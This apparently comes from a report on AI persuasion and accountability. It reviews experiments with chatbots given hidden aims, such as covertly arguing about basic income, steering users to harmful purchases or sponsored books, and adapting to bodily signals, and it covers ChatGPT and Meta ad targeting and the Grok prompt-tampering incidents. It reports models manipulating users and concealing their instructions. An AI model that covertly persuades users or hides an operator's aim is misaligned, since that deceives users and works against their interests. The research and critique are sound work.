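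The researchers did not register this pilot in advance, and payment guaranteed that people would discuss the subject. Even so, the pilot weakens the claim by Kalla and colleagues that a company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect, because the assistant hid its aim and still shifted people's opinions. An operator could get a similar result without paying anyone if enough users brought up the subject themselves.

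The main experiment has other limits, some of which make covert persuasion look easier than it would be. Opinions on basic income should change easily, and people paid to hold ten conversations a week give an assistant more chances to persuade them than most users would. For other reasons, the results probably understate what a determined company could do. The instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might use the same assistant.

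Small effects can matter when an assistant has many users. If the one-percentage-point estimate held for ten million people, 100,000 more of them would support the operator's side. At that scale, the confidence interval runs from 160,000 people moving away from the operator's side to 370,000 moving toward it, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out an effect of that size. A company could also slant answers on many subjects at once, though that would give outsiders more chances to notice.

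The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They also said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Kalla and colleagues infer that covert persuasion could drive customers away. But the covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and, despite what they said about future use, sent about as many messages.

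### Whether the laboratory effects appear in ordinary use

The shortage of openings was already a known problem. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) judged that campaigns could scale up traditional persuasion much more easily than chatbot persuasion. Felix Simon, an Oxford academic, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention and shifting an established view are harder than being persuasive. He cites the estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform a campaign.

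Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the money paid for advertisements, not conversations, and so many things affect an election that a modest benefit from AI could go undetected.

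His figures on text messages are more relevant. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaign chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day. One campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those, or two or three in every thousand targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations gained a real audience. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But investigators report only on the operations they catch, which may be the clumsier ones.

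The Zurich experiment is an apparent exception, because its accounts won concessions from people who did not know about the study. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) considers it more realistic than most research because the accounts lied, as real propagandists would. Even so, Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible real-world effects, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The Zurich accounts also had an advantage that few campaigns have, since everyone they answered had asked strangers to argue with them.

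#### Openings at election time

Kalla and colleagues support their case with figures from *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude. In one week in late September, 0.51% of US conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

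A week in September is a poor guide to the days when people vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding. Many voters know little about the choices in such contests, and an assistant's answer may be one of the last things they read before voting. The eight-week experiment did not test a slanted answer to that kind of question. Its average result could hold for most of the year but not on the occasions when a covert instruction would have the most effect.

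#### What outsiders can observe

Even researchers invited by a company see little of its users' private chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes one of the more open arrangements, in which three outside research groups chose their own questions and could publish unflattering answers. They received counts and summaries of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves, and the system dropped any group that was too small. Those rules protect users' privacy, but they could also hide persuasion aimed at a few people. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reports of AI-assisted extremist recruitment and influence operations, and acknowledges that such cases don't show how effective the influence was.

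Kalla and colleagues answer that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could detect it by repeatedly sending the same questions and looking for changes. This would probably catch a company that pushed everyone in one direction. It would work less well against an instruction like theirs, which had the assistant argue for basic income with some users and against it with others, depending on each user's opinion. An auditor who averaged the answers would see little overall slant, and a newly created test account might not trigger the instruction at all. A lack of reported cases is therefore only modest reassurance about private chats, though it is more reassuring about public posts and campaign texts.

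### What the participants agreed to

Unlike the people in the Zurich experiment, these participants had enrolled in a study and given informed consent. The researchers told them how long it would last, what it paid, how to set up the assistant and that they might encounter persuasive information. Participants were not told that the assistant itself would have a hidden aim, that the aim concerned basic income, or that the assistant would use their survey answers to decide which side to argue.

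This resembles the proposal, made after the Zurich experiment, that people could consent to a type of deception without knowing the details. But "persuasive information" describes the deception only loosely. A participant could reasonably have expected some one-sided material, but not an assistant that looked for a chance to change their politics while helping with a household budget. In simulated tests, DeepSeek did not reveal its instructions when asked about them. The Belmont commissioners wanted researchers to answer direct questions truthfully, and participants in this study would naturally have put such questions to the assistant.

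The Yale and Columbia review boards declared the study exempt, meaning it fell into a category that does not need full review under US rules. An exemption does not establish that the concealment was justified, but there is a good case that it was. Full disclosure would have ruined the test, and a few sentences about an economic policy carry little risk.

The social media pilot is harder to defend, because it concerned health. The assistant had instructions not to volunteer harms or caveats and to steer web searches towards favourable sources, but also to drop the argument if a user showed distress. Three weeks later, participants who had used this version were still less likely to agree that too much social media harms young people's mental health, and a parent might act on that view.

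Debriefing could have corrected it, but Kalla and colleagues report none for either the pilot or the main experiment. They had a reason to wait while they still planned a second survey, since an explanation would have affected the answers, but that reason no longer applied once they cancelled that survey. They had participants' contact details and a record of which version each person had used, so they could have told each of them which way the assistant had argued.

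## Assistants that serve a hidden interest: sales, advice and covert sensing

The assistant that argued covertly about basic income had little effect, partly because its users seldom raised the subject. A company with something to sell has more chances to persuade, because people already ask chatbots which phone to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. They usually assume the answer is meant to help them. If the operator has given the assistant a different aim, users who ask for advice may get persuasion without realizing it.

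### Advice that works against the user

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants whose hidden aim was to leave people worse off. Each of 233 participants made three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or about how to respond to emotional difficulties, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that resembled a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price and continuing fees. The harmful responses were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

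Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the assistants ran on GPT-4o and received the participant's results from a short personality test. The neutral assistant was instructed to benefit the user. The second was secretly instructed to steer the user towards one of the harmful options, and was scored 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. The third was given the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics from psychological research, including guilt trips and urgency.

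| Decisions | Assistant | Shifts to a harmful option | Shifts towards the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. The figures in the table are more likely to be right, because they fit the 49.4% overall rate the researchers report for financial decisions.

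A hidden aim therefore raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. The researchers also counted moves from one harmful option to another, so some of the participants who shifted had not given up a good choice. Participants also had no money at stake, and people might be more careful when they could lose their own.

The list of tactics did not increase the overall rate of harmful shifts. It seemed to make the hidden option more attractive in financial decisions and less attractive in emotional ones. With about 39 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even without the list, the assistant's prompt told it to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result suggests that an operator needs no expertise in manipulation, because the model can choose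 effective tactics without a list.

Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask directly about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned signs of them. In financial decisions, 13.2% did so when the assistant had only a hidden aim, and 28.9% when it also had the list of tactics. In emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did in either group. The explicit tactics may therefore have made the assistant easier to detect without making it more successful.

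### Steering people towards a sponsored book

These assistants count as manipulative on any of the main philosophical accounts, since their operators wanted people to choose badly and hid that aim. Ordinary selling is less clear-cut, because the product may suit the buyer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied ordinary selling with 2,012 Americans who read e-books.

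Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The last column of the table measures whether people could tell which books the system had promoted. It is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

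| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

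Random choice would have produced about 20%, so neither placing a book first nor simply moving from a search page to a chat had much effect. Choices changed when the model was told to persuade. Only 22.3% of people in the third group reported any bias, though most of those who did could say which books the chatbot had favoured.

The models promoted sponsored books mainly by describing the rivals less fully and less favorably. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and they were far more likely to attach caveats to the rivals or describe them flatly. These two habits were the best predictors of a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their wording in response to each conversation. Outright false claims were rare, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the slant, as with the truth-constrained chatbot that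 promoted conspiracy theories.

#### Labels and second thoughts

The labels and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that disclosure is "necessary but far from sufficient". That is a reasonable reading, but the standard errors are also consistent with a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled and unlabelled groups were also recruited separately, a few weeks apart. People can learn from a label that somebody paid to promote a product, but not that the chatbot is playing down everything else, which they would need to know to discount its advice.

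After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups, and the researchers infer that the persuaded participants had real conviction. This may be too generous, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book worth about seven dollars, so few can have cared much about their choice. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in each group that the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points in the search group. The researchers call the fall modest, but only about 35% had kept the book before the disclosure, so a 5-point fall is roughly one in seven of them.

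The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average because the researchers picked them at random, and choosing a bad novel does little harm. The same method would matter more if it were used to sell loans or medical products. A real advertiser could also target the people most likely to want its products, which would probably increase the effect.

The researchers recruited people who had told the survey company they would take part in studies involving deception, and debriefed them before their final choice. The participants' agreement is close to the general consent to unspecified deception that a reader proposed after the Zurich experiment. Customers of a real shopping assistant have not agreed to be deceived, and nobody debriefs them.

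### Advertisements written for a personality

Personalisation was also much more common in the descriptions of sponsored books, and was a weaker predictor of people's choices. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, tested personalisation more directly. They had GPT-3.5, by then an old model, write one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone, one for people high in openness (a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas) and one for people high in neuroticism (proneness to worry). They compared these with advertisements people had written for the same traits.

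Among 400 participants, those high in openness rated the model's advertisement tailored to that trait 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among the others. Tailoring to neuroticism brought no benefit, whether the model or a human wrote the advertisement. When participants saw all four advertisements together, they chose one of the model's two 51.1% of the time and one of the human-written two 48.9% of the time. Because each source supplied only one advertisement per trait, the results depend heavily on the wording of four sentences.

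In a second study, 800 people chose between complete advertisements with pictures, none of them tailored to an individual. They preferred the AI-made one 59.1% of the time. This preference was strongest for advertisements that appealed to authority or popularity, and negligible for those that claimed supplies were limited.

When participants were asked afterwards which advertisement AI had made, 58.4% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who answered correctly had split almost evenly, with 50.3% choosing the AI version, though Meguellati and colleagues say that AI advertisements still won in this group. The comparison also cannot show how a label would affect choices, because participants guessed the source after choosing, and some may have decided that the advertisement they disliked must have come from a machine.

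### Adapting to signals from the body

All these systems tailored their messages to what people had written or answered, but the November 2026 study *Sensed but Not Told* used information that people did not know they were giving. Its 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the researchers gave the model figures on how much the person's pulse and pupils had varied during the latest turn, and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

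Before participants were told about the signals, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it did not. Afterwards, the difference shrank to 0.33 and was no longer significant. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might explain some of the change. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

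It is also unclear whether the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive, because the version without them also lacked the instruction to infer a person's state and adapt to it. With both, the model asked fewer questions and made more assertions, and that style might have persuaded people even if its guesses about their feelings were wrong. A third version with the same instruction but random numbers in place of the signals would have helped to separate these explanations. The study had only 24 participants, so it gives an early indication that covert sensing could work but cannot reliably estimate how well.

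#### What consent to a sensor covers

The participants had consented to the study, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. Outside a laboratory, someone might accept a headset's sensors because they adjust the picture, or a watch's because they measure heart rate during a run. A company could argue that this person has already agreed to let it collect the data, and that using the data in a conversation requires no further collection.

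The argument fails if, as Eyal holds, consent covers an act only under a certain description. Someone who lets a watch record their pulse for fitness has not thereby agreed to let a sales assistant use it to judge when their resistance is weakening. The purpose changes the risk, because a fitness feature can usually do no worse than give bad exercise advice, while a persuader can use the same reading against the wearer's interests.

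People can't see a model receive their pupil measurements, and they have little control over their pupils. Even after the disclosure, one participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." This weakens a better defence of the practice, which is that people read each other's bodies all the time. A good salesperson notices a frown and changes approach without asking for consent, but the customer can see the salesperson looking and can keep a straight face.

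The researchers recommend a continuous indicator that shows when an agent has access to bodily data, and a log of what it received and how its instructions told it to respond. They also want a mode that removes both the data and the instructions to use it but keeps the service available. Keeping the service available matters most for consent, because people are much less free to refuse if they would lose the whole product.

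### How companies use conversations to select advertisements

#### ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October, the ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company selects advertisements using the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and the advertiser's bid and targeting choices. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories of the user, and the advertisements the user has hidden or clicked. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views, but not conversations. OpenAI does not accept political advertisements. It says it does not show any advertisements near conversations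 about health or politics, or to users it identifies as under 18.

| User's choice | Effect | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off personalisation | Past chats and advertising history no longer affect selection | Advertisements still follow the current conversation |
| Delete advertising data | OpenAI stops using it for selection | Removal from its servers can take 30 days |
| Use a Temporary Chat | No advertisements in that chat | The chat cannot use ChatGPT's memory |
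| Choose the ad-free version of the free plan | No advertisements | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools, such as image generation |
| Pay for Plus or Pro | No advertisements | The subscription price |

*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy makes personalised advertising depend on the user's consent. For generic advertising, which uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, the company relies on its "legitimate interest" instead. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that asks users to opt in before personalised advertisements begin. OpenAI did not offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first. Users who refuse them will still see advertisements based on what they have just typed, which may reveal more about them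 than any other information.

OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it labels ads as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer. Its most important promise is that advertising does not affect ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI keeps that promise, its system is much more like the book experiment's placement groups, where the effect was small, than like the chatbot that steered most people to sponsored books.

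OpenAI also reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is poor evidence that the answers are independent, because most of the people whom a chatbot steered towards sponsored books did not notice, and they rated the experience more highly than people who had used the search page. To test that independence, outsiders would have to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without advertising, across many users and products. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements, which is a separate matter from whether the answers favour advertisers.

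Commercial pressure to make the advertisements effective is growing. By the end of August they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or outcomes. The company also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI offers marketers access to people "while they are actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions". None of this breaks the promise, but a system that optimises for sales could easily become careless in Klenk's sense.

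#### Meta

In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for hiking boots. The company promised not to use conversations about sensitive subjects, including religion, health and politics, for this purpose. It pointed users to its existing advertising preferences, but they could exclude their chats only by not using the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

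Neither company hands conversations to advertisers, but both use the data on advertisers' behalf. This falls between the two uses that Monteiro and colleagues' participants judged differently. Meta's arrangement is harder to defend as consent, because someone who asks an assistant about hiking can foresee a relevant answer, and perhaps an advertisement beside it, but may not foresee a change in what they see on another service.

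### When the company that holds the chats is sold

The sale of a company can also put its agreement with users in doubt. Many Character.AI users had long, intimate conversations with its artificial companions. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and 42 attorneys general opposed a sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

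Companies commonly reserve the right to transfer user data in a sale, and users who want to keep talking to the same companion may be glad that its history is kept. This is a fair reason to transfer the data of users who stay. It is a much weaker reason to transfer the data of those who left long ago, or who confided in a character because they trusted the original company. These users did not know who the buyer would be or what it would want.

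Chats with a companion could give a far more detailed profile of someone than the posting histories researchers have collected from Reddit. They may show what comforts or frightens the person, and how they respond when the companion asks for something. Excluding minors protects those least able to consent, but adults who agreed to talk to a companion did not agree to let a future owner study their conversations for ways to sell them things. The buyer could respect the original agreement by asking each adult before transferring their conversations, deleting those of people who do not reply, and asking again before using the conversations for any new purpose.

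### What developers forbid, and who checks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have rules about manipulation, but the rules cover different things. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit customers from using its services for political campaigning, or to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The company used to test persuasion as a dangerous capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. It removed that category in April 2025, saying it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, misuse investigations and Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Since October 2026, the Model Spec has included honesty, transparency and human agency among its central values.

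Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators (those who build products with the model) restrict what it does and give it a persona, but they may not turn it against its users. Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or dishonest persuasion. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, it should treat that as a warning sign.

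Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a possible source of severe harm. In September 2025 it added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on harmful manipulation are an example of how a developer can measure this ability. Nudging customers towards a sponsored novel is far below that threshold, even if a shop does it to millions of them.

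The book experiment was in effect an outside test of models from all three companies. The researchers told the models to promote sponsored books and, in one group, to hide the promotion. They found no significant differences between the models in any group, so any rules the developers had at the time did not reliably prevent covert selling. Concealing the promotion is harder to reconcile with a rule against deception than the promotion itself, since shops ordinarily promote their own stock and recommending a decent book may not harm a customer's interests.

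Developers do most of the checking. They can test their models before release and look for misuse afterwards, but a single conversation may appear harmless if the assistant slants it by leaving things out. The operator's system prompt would often reveal the aim, and Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of these prompts and of the models' behaviour, along with a strict separation between recommending products and promoting them. Developers have even less control over the other two models in the experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, where the developer sees neither the prompt nor the conversation.

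## Grok's replies on X: who answers for what a platform's AI says

Responsibility for Grok's automated replies on X should be comparatively easy to assign, because one company controls nearly everything about them. Elon Musk's company xAI trains the Grok chatbot, writes its instructions and runs the account it posts from. xAI bought X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Quartz reports that the combined AI and social media business is now called SpaceXAI.

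### What people ask Grok

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post or a reply, although at busy times only paying subscribers get an answer. Grok replies in public, under its own name. The person who tagged it asked for the answer and knows a machine wrote it, but the person whose post it judges and everyone else reading the thread did not ask for it.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025, just after X introduced the feature. About 80% of the requests were replies to an existing post. Users asked for information in 36.6% of requests, the largest group. In another 17.8% they asked whether something was true, and in 12.5% they drew Grok into a debate, for example by asking who was right. Half of Grok's answers arrived within three minutes.

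*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests made to Grok or Perplexity's rival bot between February and September 2025. A revised version of the paper gives a figure of about 1.56 million.

*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes users asking Grok to settle disputes about elections, wars and vaccines. Some users want a verdict on questions that have no factual answer. One asked which of three politicians a Nigerian voter should choose on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok picked Peter Obi, saying his cleaner record gave him "a narrow edge".

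#### Accuracy and sources

Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers a little more than half the time, but fact-checkers often disagree with each other too. In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's public replies matched human ratings 54.5% of the time on 100 posts, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The revised version covers 188 posts, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its figures as 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. On these posts, Grok-3 was about as likely to agree with a professional as another professional was. These percentages don't measure how often Grok is right about claims that have a clear answer, and it gets some of those wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok had misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

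Readers often can't check Grok's verdict from the reply itself. In Wack and Warren's study of requests from January and February 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

#### Effects on readers

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from these models made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. An earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), used a model that identified 90% of false headlines. When the model mislabelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline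 less.

Most of Grok's replies reach few people. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes. Averages are much higher (nearly 39 likes per reply in Migliarini and colleagues' data), so a small number of replies must get most of the attention.

People may also use Grok to avoid taking the blame for a correction. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that they made through Grok. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn a personal attack on the user, and none of the Grok corrections had. The comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the Grok corrections only asked whether a claim was true, which gives an opponent little to attack. The study also included only corrections that had received a reply, and Grok's own answer may have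 been enough to meet that condition. Still, it is plausible that users who tag Grok feel less responsible for the result, and that others hold them less responsible.

### Notes that a model writes and people approve

X also publishes AI-written text in Community Notes, short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. Volunteers propose and rate notes, and X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes too.

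Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work at SpaceXAI, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The company's own AI writer runs on two versions of Grok. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. It drafts several notes for a post, filters out those that raters would probably reject, and submits the best. It then checks the ratings every minute and may delete a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it.

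This human step is a safeguard that Grok's ordinary replies lack. But the company trained the writer on what raters had previously found helpful, so it optimises for their approval, which can differ from accuracy. Requiring agreement across political divides makes it harder to win approval with flattery or partisanship, but does less to stop errors that people on both sides find plausible.

Outsiders can run AI note writers as well. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) submitted 1,614 notes from their own system over three months and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Their system could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21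 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Raters also tended to find the AI notes less opinionated and better sourced, even though X labels them as AI-written for raters.

Miller and colleagues say that human raters remain the "ultimate authority". Raters do decide which notes appear, but only among those the company lets them approve. X does not display notes confirming that a post is accurate, for example, and Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok about. The supply of human volunteers is also uncertain. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, cites research by Zhou and Hou in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. If volunteers keep leaving, fewer people will check the notes, a growing share of which are machine-written.

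### "White genocide" in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The term refers to the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate the country's white population. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. Grok told another user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused politicians there of pushing for genocide against white people.

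A chatbot's account of its own instructions is unreliable, but xAI largely confirmed this one. It said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its values. It promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. SpaceDaily reports that xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

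xAI did not name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what had happened to them either. The Decoder points out that the company had given the same explanation in February, after a change to the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Whoever wrote the covert instruction wanted a particular political message to reach people regardless of what they had asked. It failed because it was clumsy, and users noticed within hours that Grok had mentioned South Africa in an answer about baseball. A subtler instruction would have been harder to spot, though Kalla and colleagues' eight-week experiment suggests that such passing remarks would have changed few opinions.

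xAI explained itself but did not answer to what Bovens calls a forum. It investigated its employee, announced the result on its own platform and chose the remedy. Nobody outside the company could question the person who made the change or establish who else had known about it.

#### Later incidents

The promised checks did not prevent a worse failure two months later, in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that instruction, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and later apologised, blaming a code update that had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X. This time it did not accuse anyone of acting without permission. Requiring employees to get approval is little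 protection if the company approves a bad change. Publishing the prompts was more useful because outsiders could read the new instruction, but they could not learn from it how the company trained the model or what other code shapes its replies.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users had Grok alter photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. By one estimate, the results included at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under that law. As of 3 December 2026, the European Commission's investigation had not produced a decision.

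Ofcom, the British media regulator, also opened an inquiry after reports of the images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that in October Ofcom said it remained concerned about how well X removes illegal hate and terrorist content. In November, EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reported that X had stopped training models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. SpaceX has told investors that it could face lawsuits and lose access to some markets because of inquiries into the images.

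These actions concern sexual images, illegal hate and personal data. None of them would penalise a company for slanting its chatbot's political answers.

### One owner or several

From the outside, the company was obviously responsible for the May episode, since it developed Grok, operated it and owned the platform. The people who had asked about baseball did nothing to cause the replies. Responsibility within the company is less clear. The blame might fall on the employee who wrote the instruction, the managers who had let one person change the prompt alone, or executives who had seen the same thing happen in February. Calling the change unauthorised shifts the moral blame towards the employee, but the company still has a duty to explain and repair what its product did.

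Most automated replies involve more organisations.

| Automated message | Developer | Operator | Platform | Who could stop it before readers saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's reply | xAI | xAI | X, same owner | Only the company |
| Note from X's own AI writer | xAI | xAI | X, same owner | Volunteer raters |
| Note from an outside AI writer | Varies | Researchers or independent developers | X | The operator, then volunteer raters |
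| Reply from the Polish bot | OpenAI | Researchers | X | The researchers' reviewers |
| Reply from a forum moderator's bot | An AI company | The moderator | The forum's host | The moderator, if they read drafts |

Suppose a volunteer moderator uses a commercial model to run a bot meant to calm arguments, and the bot falsely tells everyone in a thread that one member was convicted of fraud. The moderator can say that the model invented the conviction, the developer can say that it warns customers about errors, and the host can say that it only provides the forum. Each holds part of the evidence. The moderator has the prompt, the developer may have a log of the request, and the host knows which accounts read the reply.

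Each party should answer for what it controlled. The moderator should answer for choosing to let a bot discuss named people, and for the correction. The developer should answer for a fault that an ordinary customer could not have found by testing, and for ignoring misuse it knew about. The host decides whether automated accounts carry labels and whether the reply stays up once someone reports it. A member who repeats the accusation elsewhere as fact also bears some responsibility.

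Common ownership prevents this kind of blame-shifting, but it also removes a check. Reddit, which was independent of the Zurich researchers, hid the posts of many of their accounts. A developer can cut off an operator that breaks its rules. When Grok went wrong in May 2025, there was no platform or developer independent of xAI to intervene.

### Section 230 and a platform's own words

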